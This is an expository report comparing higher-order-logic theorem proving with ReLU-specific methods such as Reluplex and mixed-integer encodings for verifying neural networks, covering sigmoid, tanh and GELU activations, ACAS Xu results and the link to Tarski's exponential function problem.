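# Verifying neural networks with activation functions other than ReLU: higher-order logic compared with ReLU-specific methods

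## Networks, activation functions and the logics used to reason about them

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that every input in a given set produces an acceptable output. Testing cannot establish this, because even a small region contains far more inputs than anyone could test. A proof covers all of them, which is why it appeals to people who use networks in cars or medical diagnosis.

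Most of the methods were first developed for networks that use the ReLU activation function. An activation function is the non-linear function that a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, and ReLU's graph consists of two straight lines. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, describe the early work as almost exclusively about ReLU and similar functions made of straight pieces. Many networks now in use have curved activation functions instead, such as sigmoid, tanh or GELU, whose formulas contain exponentials or integrals. An automatic solver can handle a curve by enclosing it between straight lines. A theorem prover, a program that checks definitions and proofs written by people, can work with the exact curve, usually in higher-order logic and usually with human help. Whether exactness justifies the extra work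 is far from settled. Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues (2022), presenting their own attempt in *CheckINN*, judged that interactive theorem provers had so far played only a marginal role in the field.

### Layers and activation functions

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer applies an affine map (it multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases) and then applies an activation function to every entry of the result. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes a layer with weight matrix A, bias vector b and activation function f as the function

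f(A·x + b)

and a network as the composition of its layers. The last layer often has no activation function. Weights and biases are rational numbers, so a formula can contain them exactly. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, fit the same definition with many of the weights set to zero. Without activation functions the whole chain would collapse into a single affine map, so whatever makes a network hard to reason about comes from f.

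Three ReLU neurons are enough to compute the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Anyone can check this by hand. But Bollig also shows a network of the same shape with weights like 0.33 and 1.13, and it is no longer clear what that network computes. Trained networks have weights like these, but thousands or millions of them.

Four activation functions matter most for what follows:

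- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
- sigmoid: σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1)
- tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)
- GELU(x) = x·Φ(x)

The sigmoid rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, and tanh does the same from −1 to 1. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed GELU as a smoothed ReLU. ReLU multiplies its input x by 0 or 1 depending on the sign, while GELU multiplies it by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most x. The two functions nearly agree for large positive or negative inputs. In between, GELU dips below zero, to about −0.17 near x = −0.75, and then climbs, so it is neither convex nor monotonic.

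*Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, defines GELU as (x/2)·(1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is the error function, an integral with no closed form. Programmers often use an approximation instead. Hendrycks and Gimpel give two, 0.5x·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(x + 0.044715x³))) and x·σ(1.702x), and used the tanh formula in every experiment in their paper. "GELU" can therefore mean any of three slightly different functions, and a proof about one does not automatically apply to a network that uses another.

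Most of today's language models use smooth activation functions, meaning curved ones with no straight pieces. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original transformer (the architecture behind these models) used ReLU, while BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, often in its tanh form. Most developers have since moved to SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) finds in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU layer computes two affine maps of the same input, applies SiLU(x) = x·σ(x) to one of them, and multiplies the results entry by entry. SwiGLU therefore still contains the sigmoid σ, and the multiplication adds a second non-linearity. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports a survey in which the vast majority of widely used models rely on smooth functions. The paper uses this survey to support a theorem that needs such functions, but the result agrees with the other accounts.

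*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an exception, a language model from NVIDIA that uses squared ReLU, the function max(0, x)², in its expert layers. But the router that sends each piece of text to particular experts still contains a sigmoid. Outside language models, the sigmoid is a common last step in networks that sort inputs into two classes, because its output lies between 0 and 1.

### Verification queries

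Isac and colleagues define neural network verification as deciding whether, for a network N and a property P of its inputs and outputs, there are an x and a y such that N(x) = y and P(x, y) both hold. In practice P describes the bad case. If such a pair exists, the verification query is satisfiable and x is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the network is safe. The annual competition for verification tools follows the same convention, counting a property as proven when a tool shows the specification to be unsatisfiable (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

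The main case is robustness in a small ball around one input. Take an image x₀ of a handwritten digit that the network classifies correctly as c, and a small number ε. The query is whether some x exists with

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, N(x) = y, and yⱼ ≥ y_c for some class j other than c.

With ten digits, the last condition is an "or" over nine cases. An unsatisfiable result means no change of at most ε per pixel can alter the classification. This guarantee covers only the image tested, so a tool has to check each new image from scratch.

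Other properties compare two runs of one network, or two different networks. A fairness property, for example, can require that two loan applicants who differ only in a protected feature get the same decision. An equivalence property compares a large network with a compressed copy. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extends the standard query language to cover several networks, or several uses of one network, in the same query. Users of the older version had to merge the networks into one file first, so the file they verified was not one that anybody deployed.

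This standard puts the query and the network in separate files. The query constrains inputs and outputs, and the trained network is stored in ONNX, a common exchange format. The same robustness query therefore works unchanged for a ReLU network and a sigmoid network, and the sigmoid adds difficulty only through the equation N(x) = y.

A verifier is sound if every answer it gives is correct, so it never returns "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable query or "satisfiable" for an unsatisfiable one. It is complete if it always terminates with an answer. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that never answers is sound and one that always answers "satisfiable" is complete. Users mostly care more about soundness. The competition's scoring reflects this by giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout or "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer.

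Soundness also depends on whether a network is modelled with real or floating-point numbers. According to Roy and colleagues, many solvers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, while the deployed program uses floating-point arithmetic and rounds at each step. An answer that is correct for the reals can therefore be wrong for the program. Their standard requires whoever writes a query to declare the type "real", which explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding. The competition rules also allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, but they put counterexamples whose outputs meet it only to within 10⁻⁴ in a separate category. The logics below all use real numbers, so a proof in any of them may not hold for the deployed program unless rounding is also modelled.

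### Four logics, from linear arithmetic upwards

A query to a logical tool must spell out N(x) = y neuron by neuron. Some activation functions require a more expressive logic for this than others.

Linear real arithmetic is the most modest of the logics. Its formulas contain real variables, addition, multiplication by rational constants and comparison, combined with "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers over numbers. For a ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output y, Bollig's formula amounts to

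(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

together with a linear equation that defines z. The two sides of the "or" are the two straight pieces of ReLU. A whole network is a long conjunction of such formulas, and its length grows only polynomially with the network. The logic can also express more than verification queries. "For every output there is an input that produces it" is a perfectly good formula, but it alternates "for every" and "there is", and a query has only "there is".

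Polynomial real arithmetic adds the product of two variables. That is what squared ReLU needs:

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z·z)

This logic can also express the entry-by-entry multiplication in SwiGLU, but not the sigmoid inside it. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every formula of this logic, but a later procedure that Bollig cites takes doubly exponential time.

No polynomial formula describes the sigmoid exactly. For that one adds the exponential function, and then a sigmoid neuron takes a single equation, with tanh close behind:

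y·(1 + e^z) = e^z

y·(e^(2z) + 1) = e^(2z) − 1

It is an open question whether any algorithm decides all formulas of this kind. The logic has no symbol for the error function, which the exact definition of GELU uses. The logic can express the approximation x·σ(1.702x), and also the tanh approximation if √(2/π) is replaced by the decimal that a program stores. Isac and colleagues studied ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, but not exact GELU.

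In all of these logics a variable stands for a number, and the list of available functions is fixed in advance. Higher-order logic drops both restrictions. Its variables may stand for functions and predicates, so one formula can cover a neuron with any activation function a:

for every a: if a(u) ≤ a(v) whenever u ≤ v, then a(w·x + b) ≤ a(w·x′ + b) whenever w ≥ 0 and x ≤ x′.

A neuron with a non-decreasing activation function and a non-negative weight is itself non-decreasing. This applies to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but not to GELU, which decreases over part of its domain. Users can also define new functions inside the logic, such as the exponential as the limit of a series or the error function as an integral. The sigmoid then has an ordinary definition in terms of the exponential, as it does in Isabelle.

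Desmartin and colleagues distinguish structural properties from reachability properties. A structural property concerns every network of a given form, whatever its weights. A reachability property, which this report calls a single-network property, concerns the inputs and outputs of one trained network with fixed weights. Robustness around an image is an example. Single-network properties seldom need variables for functions, but they do need a way to handle a lot of arithmetic about one particular function.

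### Solvers, provers and three different abilities

An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides whether a formula over numbers and other data can be satisfied. It returns either values for the variables that satisfy the formula or the answer "unsatisfiable". A solver can handle only the kinds of arithmetic that its algorithms cover. Z3, a widely used solver, has a version of the simplex method for linear arithmetic and a separate procedure for polynomials. Desmartin and colleagues note that polynomials are not enough for the non-linear activation functions in real networks, and that solvers therefore usually support only functions like ReLU. Reluplex, the best-known early example, extended the simplex method to ReLU.

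With a theorem prover, the user writes the definitions and the theorem and supplies a proof, or enough of one for built-in search to complete it. The program checks that each step follows by the rules of its logic. The guarantee comes from this check, so it does not depend on how the proof was found.

Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic in the strict sense, but some other provers do not. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use dependent type theory, which also allows quantification over functions and lets a type depend on a value. "3 × 2 matrix" can therefore be a type, and the prover rejects products of matrices with incompatible dimensions. Imandra, the prover behind *CheckINN*, uses what Desmartin and colleagues call a "computational fragment of HOL". Functions written in it are also executable OCaml programs, and a layer takes its activation function as an argument. Imandra has no dependent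 types, so the library checks matrix dimensions at run time. Imandra also combines interactive proof with considerable automation, including decision procedures like those in SMT solvers, so provers and solvers are less distinct than they first appear.

Logics differ in which properties they can express, whether those properties can be decided automatically, and whether they can be proved with human help. A more expressive logic can be harder to automate. Algorithms can decide every formula of linear arithmetic, but the function a sigmoid neuron computes cannot be expressed in it. Arithmetic with the exponential function can express the sigmoid, though nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide all its formulas. Higher-order logic can express nearly any claim about a network, but a proof may depend on a person having the right idea. A prover's ability to define GELU exactly is therefore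 not, by itself, evidence that it can verify a GELU network of useful size.

### A network with two neurons

A tiny example makes these differences concrete. Let

N(x) = a(x) − a(x − 1), for x between −1 and 2,

where a is either ReLU or the sigmoid. As a network it has one input and a hidden layer of two neurons. Both neurons have weight 1, their biases are 0 and −1, and the output layer subtracts the second neuron from the first. For ReLU, the property to prove is N(x) ≤ 1. For the sigmoid it is N(x) ≤ 1/4, and the query, written out in arithmetic with the exponential function, is whether there are numbers x, y₁ and y₂ with

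−1 ≤ x ≤ 2, y₁·(1 + eˣ) = eˣ, y₂·(1 + eˣ⁻¹) = eˣ⁻¹, and y₁ − y₂ > 1/4.

No input in the interval violates the property. The sigmoid network's output is about 0.150 at both ends of the interval and reaches its maximum, about 0.2449, at x = 0.5. A plot makes this clear but doesn't prove it, because it evaluates the network at only finitely many points. The property holds with a margin of only about 0.005, so any method that replaces the two sigmoid curves with something simpler must keep its total error at the peak below that.

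## Why ReLU networks are easier to verify

The ReLU version of the two-neuron example is short enough to verify by hand. Call a ReLU neuron active when its weighted sum is at least 0 and inactive when the sum is at most 0. Two neurons have four on/off patterns:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Inputs with this pattern | N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x |
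| active | active | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| inactive | active | none (x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1) | |

One pattern is impossible, and the other three give straight pieces that never rise above 1, which proves that N(x) ≤ 1. The output equals 1 from x = 1 to x = 2, so the property holds with no margin. The proof still works because it uses no approximations.

### One linear program per pattern

The same argument works for any ReLU network. Once we fix a pattern, each active neuron computes y = z and each inactive one computes y = 0, where z is the weighted sum. Both are linear, so the whole network becomes a single affine map. An input has this pattern when z ≥ 0 for every active neuron and z ≤ 0 for every inactive one, and these conditions are also linear in the input. If the property is linear too, we can find out whether any input with this pattern violates it by checking whether a system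 of linear inequalities has a solution. This is a linear program, and very good algorithms for solving these have existed for decades.

A network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ activation patterns, so a query turns into at most 2ⁿ linear programs. An "or" in the property multiplies this limit by the number of alternatives, which is nine for the wrong digits in the robustness query. The query is satisfiable exactly when at least one of these programs has a solution, so solving them all with exact arithmetic is a sound and complete method.

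Checking every activation pattern is feasible only for tiny networks, since a network with 300 ReLU neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Practical verifiers therefore try to skip most of them, which is often possible because many patterns can't occur and many neurons never change state over the inputs being checked.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off choosing a pattern for as long as possible. Its algorithm extends the simplex method, which searches for a solution to linear equations whose variables have lower and upper bounds. Simplex stores the equations in a table, called the tableau, and keeps a current value for each variable. Each equation has one variable alone on its left side, called a basic variable, whose value is computed from the variables on the right. If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, simplex changes its value directly. If a basic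 variable is out of bounds, simplex swaps it with a variable on the right of its equation that can change within its own bounds to help correct the violation. If there is no such variable, the system has no solution.

Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, b for the weighted sum and f for the output. At first it treats them as unrelated, except that f cannot be negative. It finds values that satisfy the equations and bounds, then checks for pairs that violate f = max(0, b).

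Suppose we ask whether the two-neuron network can output 0.5 or more. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = x − 1 and y = f₁ − f₂, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 0.5. Leaving out some bookkeeping variables, one possible run is:

1. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too small and b₂ = x − 1 is false. Simplex raises y to 0.5, raises f₁ to 0.5 to match, and lowers b₂ to −1.
2. All the equations and bounds now hold. The second pair is fine (b₂ = −1, f₂ = 0), but the first is wrong, because b₁ = 0 and f₁ = 0.5.
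3. Reluplex repairs the first pair by raising b₁ to 0.5. That breaks b₁ = x, so simplex raises x to 0.5 as well, and b₂ becomes −0.5.
4. Both pairs are now correct. The query is satisfiable, with x = 0.5.

So far, Reluplex has not had to consider separate cases for whether a neuron is active. It does have to if we ask for y > 1, which is impossible. The equations and bounds alone still have solutions, such as f₁ = 1.1 and f₂ = 0, so simplex cannot reject the query, and every repair of a pair violates another constraint. After a set number of repairs to the same pair (five, in the experiments), Reluplex splits the problem into one case with b ≤ 0 and another with b ≥ 0.

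Splitting on the first neuron is enough to settle the query. If the neuron is inactive, f₁ = 0 and y cannot be positive. If it is active, f₁ = x, so y = x − f₂, and the query requires y > 1. Since f₂ is at least 0, x must be greater than 1, so b₂ = x − 1 is positive. The second neuron is therefore active too, which makes the output exactly 1 and contradicts y > 1.

Reluplex works in large part because it infers new bounds in this way. On the aircraft networks described below, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed all the rest. Like standard SMT solvers, Reluplex also undoes all the later splits at once when a contradiction comes from an early one.

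The paper proves that the Reluplex rules are sound and complete. The program has a weaker guarantee because it uses floating-point numbers, as exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 swaps and rebuilds the tableau if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

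### The mixed-integer encoding

Another option is to hand the query to a mixed-integer solver, an optimiser for linear inequalities in which some variables may only take the values 0 and 1. Suppose we know that a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Add a 0/1 variable d that records whether the neuron is active, and write

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

If d = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If d = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and then the second forces z ≤ 0. So the four inequalities describe ReLU exactly.

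The bounds l and u matter because of how these solvers work. They start by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. The neuron can then take any (z, y) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whose top edge is

y = u·(z − l)/(u − l).

In the two-neuron example, z runs from −1 to 2 for the first neuron and from −2 to 1 for the second. The relaxed problem has a maximum of 4/3, at x = 1. That is too high to prove N(x) ≤ 1, so the solver tries d = 0 and d = 1 for the first neuron. The maximum is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, which completes the proof. With bounds of −1000 and 1000 for both neurons, the first relaxation would have had a maximum of 500.5. On a network with many neurons, bounds that loose are almost useless to the solver, and it has to branch far more.

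If we split the triangle at z = 0 and recompute it on each side, we get the two straight pieces of ReLU. The neuron is then exactly linear in both cases and never needs another split. A sigmoid is still curved on both sides of any split, so a verifier that encloses it between straight lines always has some error left.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, and four SMT solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries about two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the others, apparently whenever it had to branch. Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

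I would not draw strong conclusions from Gurobi's result, because its encoding used one very large constant in place of l and u. Mixed-integer encodings are still used. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, applies one to smaller networks after computing tight bounds for the neurons.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Probably no method can avoid the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Isac and colleagues note that the same is true for piecewise linear activation functions in general.

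A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, which we check by running the network on it. To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not q" becomes 1 − q, and a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

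1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the query is whether the sum can equal n.

The translation still has to force each network input to be 0 or 1, or very close, because inputs can be any number from 0 to 1. The paper's formula for this step doesn't quite work, because it also accepts an input of 1/2. An easy fix is to add an output ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x and require it to be 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, this expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is 0 only at the two ends.

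The 2026 competition includes a benchmark built on the same idea. Its 100 networks encode random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so the benchmark is useful for catching bugs in verifiers.

NP-completeness makes large ReLU networks hard to verify, but it also limits how hard the problem can be. Some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, and every satisfiable query has a counterexample that is easy to check. Nobody has shown the same for exact queries about sigmoid networks.

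### ACAS Xu, then and now

The best-known test of Reluplex was on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises that the aircraft is clear of conflict or that it should make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers trained 45 neural networks to replace the table. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB.

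Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Its five outputs are scores, one for each possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. These are six of them, with the total time converted from seconds:

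| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | holds for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 3.5 hours |
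| Intruder far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The violation confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

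Difficulty also depends heavily on the size of the input region. For one point in a robustness test, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01 and about 4 hours when it could change by up to 0.1. In a larger region, more neurons can be either active or inactive, so the verifier has more cases to check.

These results were impressive in 2017, since the earlier specialised tools that Katz and colleagues cite could handle only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Today ACAS Xu is a standard exercise. The 2026 competition turns the ten properties into 186 queries and allows 116 seconds for each. Reluplex's average time per network exceeded 116 seconds for every property it finished, though it ran on older hardware.

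All 13 tools in the competition report entered the benchmark. The organisers limited each query to 116 seconds so that the whole set would fit into six hours. The limit shows how fast people expect tools to be, but it is not proof that tools now solve every query.

Most of the leading tools now compute bounds for the whole network first, often on a graphics processor, and split the problem into cases only if those bounds are too loose. For networks with only five inputs, they can also split the input region instead of the neurons. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, is closer to Reluplex and keeps the structure of an SMT solver.

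Another 2026 benchmark, Relusplitter, takes old queries, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network as an equivalent one in which fewer neurons stay on one side of zero. The new versions are meant to be harder because modern tools solve many existing queries too easily. Theorem provers are well behind specialised tools on ACAS Xu. Desmartin and colleagues proved ACAS Xu properties in the theorem prover Imandra, but could not match those tools' performance.

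### Other functions made of straight pieces

None of this depends on ReLU in particular. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, apply the same reasoning to four more functions:

- leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant γ instead of replacing them with 0
- hard tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1
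- hard sigmoid, a straight-line imitation of the sigmoid
- the unit step, which jumps from one constant value to another

The method pushes a set of inputs through the network layer by layer. Each set is a "star", a polyhedron represented so that affine maps are easy to compute. At each neuron, the exact version cuts the star where the activation function switches pieces and applies the matching linear map to each part. Hard tanh has three pieces, so a single neuron can split one star into three.

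The number of stars can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so Antal and colleagues also give an approximate version that keeps a single star and encloses the function between straight lines. For leaky ReLU with z between l and u, the enclosure is again a triangle, with a top edge from (l, γl) to (u, u). The approximate version is faster, but it sometimes fails to prove a property that is true.

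They implemented both versions for all four functions and tested them on four benchmarks, including a thermostat controller and a sonar classifier. They also worked out in their paper how to treat inputs with no upper or lower limit, but the program does not support such inputs yet.

A ReLU verifier can often handle such functions without any new theory, because a few ReLUs reproduce them exactly:

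leaky ReLU(x) = ReLU(x) − γ·ReLU(−x)

hard tanh(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

The ReLU version of the two-neuron example is a kind of hard sigmoid, since it clips x to the range from 0 to 1. ReLUs can also express max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, because repeating the three-neuron network that computes the larger of two numbers handles patches of any size. ReLUs can't express the unit step, because it has a jump and no combination of ReLUs does, but splitting into cases still works for it.

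Squared ReLU falls outside the family, because its active case is quadratic and no longer gives a linear program.

### How much of the focus on ReLU is mathematical

A piecewise linear neuron, such as a ReLU, can be described exactly with a few linear cases. Some of the early tools that were limited to 20 hidden neurons were built for sigmoid networks. They approximated each sigmoid with linear pieces and refined the pieces whenever the solver returned a false counterexample. Reluplex did not need this repeated refinement, and it handled networks with 300 neurons.

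There are also practical reasons. ReLU was very widely used when this research took off, so a tool for ReLU networks worked on the networks people had. Once ACAS Xu and similar ReLU benchmarks became standard, new tools had to do well on them to get noticed. Some tools still support only ReLU, including Bright, one of the 2026 entrants.

Benchmark designers also adapt their problems to the tools. A 2026 benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor drone controller replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that ReLU is the only non-linearity. This makes the query easier to run, but the result applies to the approximation and not directly to the drone.

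File formats have had a more mixed effect. The older query language has no sine or cosine, so a power-grid benchmark includes these functions in its network file, along with a sigmoid. The part of the network that makes predictions uses only ReLU.

The competition report gives a rough idea of the balance today. It lists 30 scored benchmarks, and its overview describes the network types for 25 of them:

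| Non-linear functions named in the overview | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| ReLU only | 14 |
| Other functions without curves, such as max pooling, clipping or sign | 3 |
| At least one curved function | 6 |
| Vision transformers, with no curved function named | 2 |

Of the 25, 17 use only ReLU and similar functions. Of the six with a named curved function, four contain a sigmoid, one a softmax (which turns scores into probabilities using exponentials) and one a squaring operation. The two vision transformers probably also use a curved function, since transformers normally use softmax, and that would bring the total to eight, or about a third. Tanh and GELU do not appear in the overview, even though GELU and its relatives are the usual choice in language models.

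## What theory says about sigmoid, tanh and other smooth functions

A complete verifier is an algorithm that always terminates with a correct answer. One exists for ReLU networks, though it sometimes needs exponential time. Nobody knows whether one is possible for networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons, and Isac and colleagues knew of none in 2023. They proved that, for one particular set of activation functions, finding a complete verifier is equivalent to solving a problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the early 1950s.

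### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski's algorithm for polynomial real arithmetic works by removing quantifiers. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, which does not contain x. Once all the quantifiers are gone, the algorithm only has to compare known numbers.

Tarski then asked whether an algorithm still exists if formulas may also contain eˣ. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) reports that some of these formulas have no quantifier-free equivalent, but that Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that each has an equivalent whose only quantifiers are "there is", all at the front. Logicians call a theory with this property model-complete. Verification queries also have this form, with only "there is" quantifiers at the front.

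### From networks to exponentials

One direction of the equivalence is easy. If Tarski's algorithm exists, we can verify a network by writing each neuron as an equation. Isac and colleagues use this small network as an example:

N(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 4·σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃))

The query asks whether inputs between 0 and 1 can produce an output y between 1 and 2. Writing b for weighted sums and f for neuron outputs, it becomes:

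- 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for each input, and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2
- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and b₂ = x₂ − x₃
- f₁ = b₁ if b₁ > 0 and f₁ = 0 otherwise, and the same for f₂ and b₂
- b₃ = f₁ − f₂ and f₃·(exp(b₃) + 1) = exp(b₃)
- y = 4·f₃

The query is satisfiable because setting all the inputs to 0 gives y = 2. Tanh works the same way. So does NLReLU, a logarithmic variant of ReLU defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1), since y = NLReLU(x) means e^y = ReLU(x) + 1. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) had already used this translation for sigmoid networks.

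### From exponentials to networks

For the other direction, suppose we have a complete verifier for networks with these activation functions and want to use it to solve Tarski's problem. A query can contain addition, comparison, multiplication by constants and the activation functions. It can't contain the exponential function or the product of two variables, so we have to construct both from these operations.

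Isac and colleagues start with the logarithm. If x ≥ 1, then ln(x) = NLReLU(x − 1). If x lies between 0 and 1, they run neurons backwards. A query can require a number a with σ(a) = x, which makes a the inverse sigmoid of x. The three ingredients are

- σ⁻¹(x) = ln(x) − ln(1 − x)
- 2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

Taking the first, subtracting the second and adding the third leaves ln(x).

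The exponential can then be defined using the logarithm, because y = eˣ means x = ln(y). Multiplication can be defined the same way, because ln(a·b) = ln(a) + ln(b) for positive a and b, and a few extra cases handle zero and negative numbers.

That leaves the quantifiers. Tarski's problem includes formulas that alternate "for every" and "there is", which a verifier cannot accept. Wilkie's theorem guarantees an equivalent formula with only "there is", but Isac and colleagues knew of no way to compute it. They therefore use the function e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)) in place of the full exponential. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that an algorithm can convert any formula with this function into "there is" form, and that deciding all such formulas is enough to solve Tarski's problem. In a query, y = e(x) turns into three conditions:

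a = ln(y), a·(b + 1) = 1, b = x·x

Bollig proves a version of the equivalence for a specification language that allows all quantifiers. That version doesn't need model-completeness, but it is about a much larger class of questions than verification queries.

### Which activation functions the proof needs

The theorem covers networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. ReLU and tanh need no separate treatment, because ReLU is a case split and tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1.

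NLReLU is different. Isac and colleagues say that their second direction requires it, and they hoped to remove it because few people use it. In fact, NLReLU would be enough by itself. If a, b and c are at least 0, the equation

NLReLU(a) + NLReLU(b) = NLReLU(c)

means that (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + c, so a·b = c − a − b. This gives us multiplication. For x ≥ 0, we also get y = eˣ from NLReLU(y − 1) = x with y ≥ 1, and negative x only needs a reciprocal.

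The hard direction therefore applies to NLReLU. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh neurons, the proof shows only that an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify the networks, so verifying them could still be easier than Tarski's problem. The same is true of SwiGLU and the two common approximations of GELU, but the theorem doesn't cover exact GELU.

### An exact proof for the two-neuron example

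Some sigmoid queries reduce to polynomials. In the two-neuron example, let t = eˣ. Then σ(x) = t/(1 + t) and σ(x − 1) = t/(e + t). Multiplying out the denominators, which are positive, turns the query N(x) > 1/4 into

t² + (5 − 3e)·t + e < 0

This quadratic is negative somewhere only if its discriminant, (9e − 25)(e − 1), is positive. That would require e > 25/9, or about 2.778. Since e is about 2.718, the property holds for every real x, not just those between −1 and 2.

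Ivanov and colleagues use the same substitution to prove that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, provided that each input ranges over an interval and the property concerns only the outputs. They also need certain exponentials of the biases and interval endpoints to be rational. Because eʳ is irrational for every rational r except 0, a network with non-zero rational biases fails this condition. The two-neuron example also fails it, which is why the number e is still in the quadratic. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because slightly changing the network's parameters is enough to satisfy it.

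That isn't a problem here, because a computer can calculate e to a few digits and compare it with 25/9. With more hidden layers, the output of one sigmoid goes into the exponent of the next, and the substitution no longer removes all the exponentials. An algorithm may then have to determine whether an expression with nested exponentials is exactly zero. Calculating enough digits will eventually show that an expression isn't zero if that is the case, but no number of digits can prove that it is.

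### Schanuel's conjecture

Schanuel's conjecture would rule out unexpected coincidences of this kind. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) states it for complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a combination of them with rational coefficients is zero only if every coefficient is zero. The conjecture is that the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ include at least n that together satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

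With n = 1 and z₁ = 1, this means that e is not the root of any such polynomial, which Charles Hermite proved in 1873. With n = 2, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e, it means that no polynomial equation links e and e^e. Nobody has even proved that e^e is irrational.

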